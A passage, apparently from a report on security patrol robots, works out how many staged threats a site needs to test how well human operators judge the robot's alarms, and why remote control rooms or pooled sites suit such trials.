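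Measuring the size of a loss takes more. To estimate a loss of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the site needs:

1.96<sup>2</sup> × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.03<sup>2</sup> ≈ 384

These are threats that the robot has flagged. If it flags 95% of them, the site has to stage about 404.

Comparing arrangements needs an even larger sample. If feedback cuts the loss from 10% to 5%, each group needs to judge about 430 flagged threats for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

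Because operators differ, 384 verdicts from four people give a less precise estimate for operators in general than 384 from forty. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener were enough for a rough ranking, which implies that around 2% of the variation in single verdicts came from lasting differences between screeners. If patrol operators vary by the same amount, testing four people on 96 threats each would give a margin of about 5 points for operators in general and 3 points for those four people.

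Serious harm is so rare that a single site may never measure it well. Even if guards stop 300 people without injuring anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as 1%.

A small site would also struggle to reach 384 staged threats. With 209 alarms a month, it would need more than five years at the airport's insertion rate of 2.9%. It could finish in about seven months by inserting 52 a month, but staged threats would then make up a fifth of the operator's clips. People catch more threats when threats are common, so the test would overstate the share she catches in normal work.

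A remote control room that handles 60 alarms an hour could finish this trial in a month, with staged threats making up less than 1% of its clips. Companies that monitor robots for many customers are therefore best placed to run it, and small sites could pool their results.
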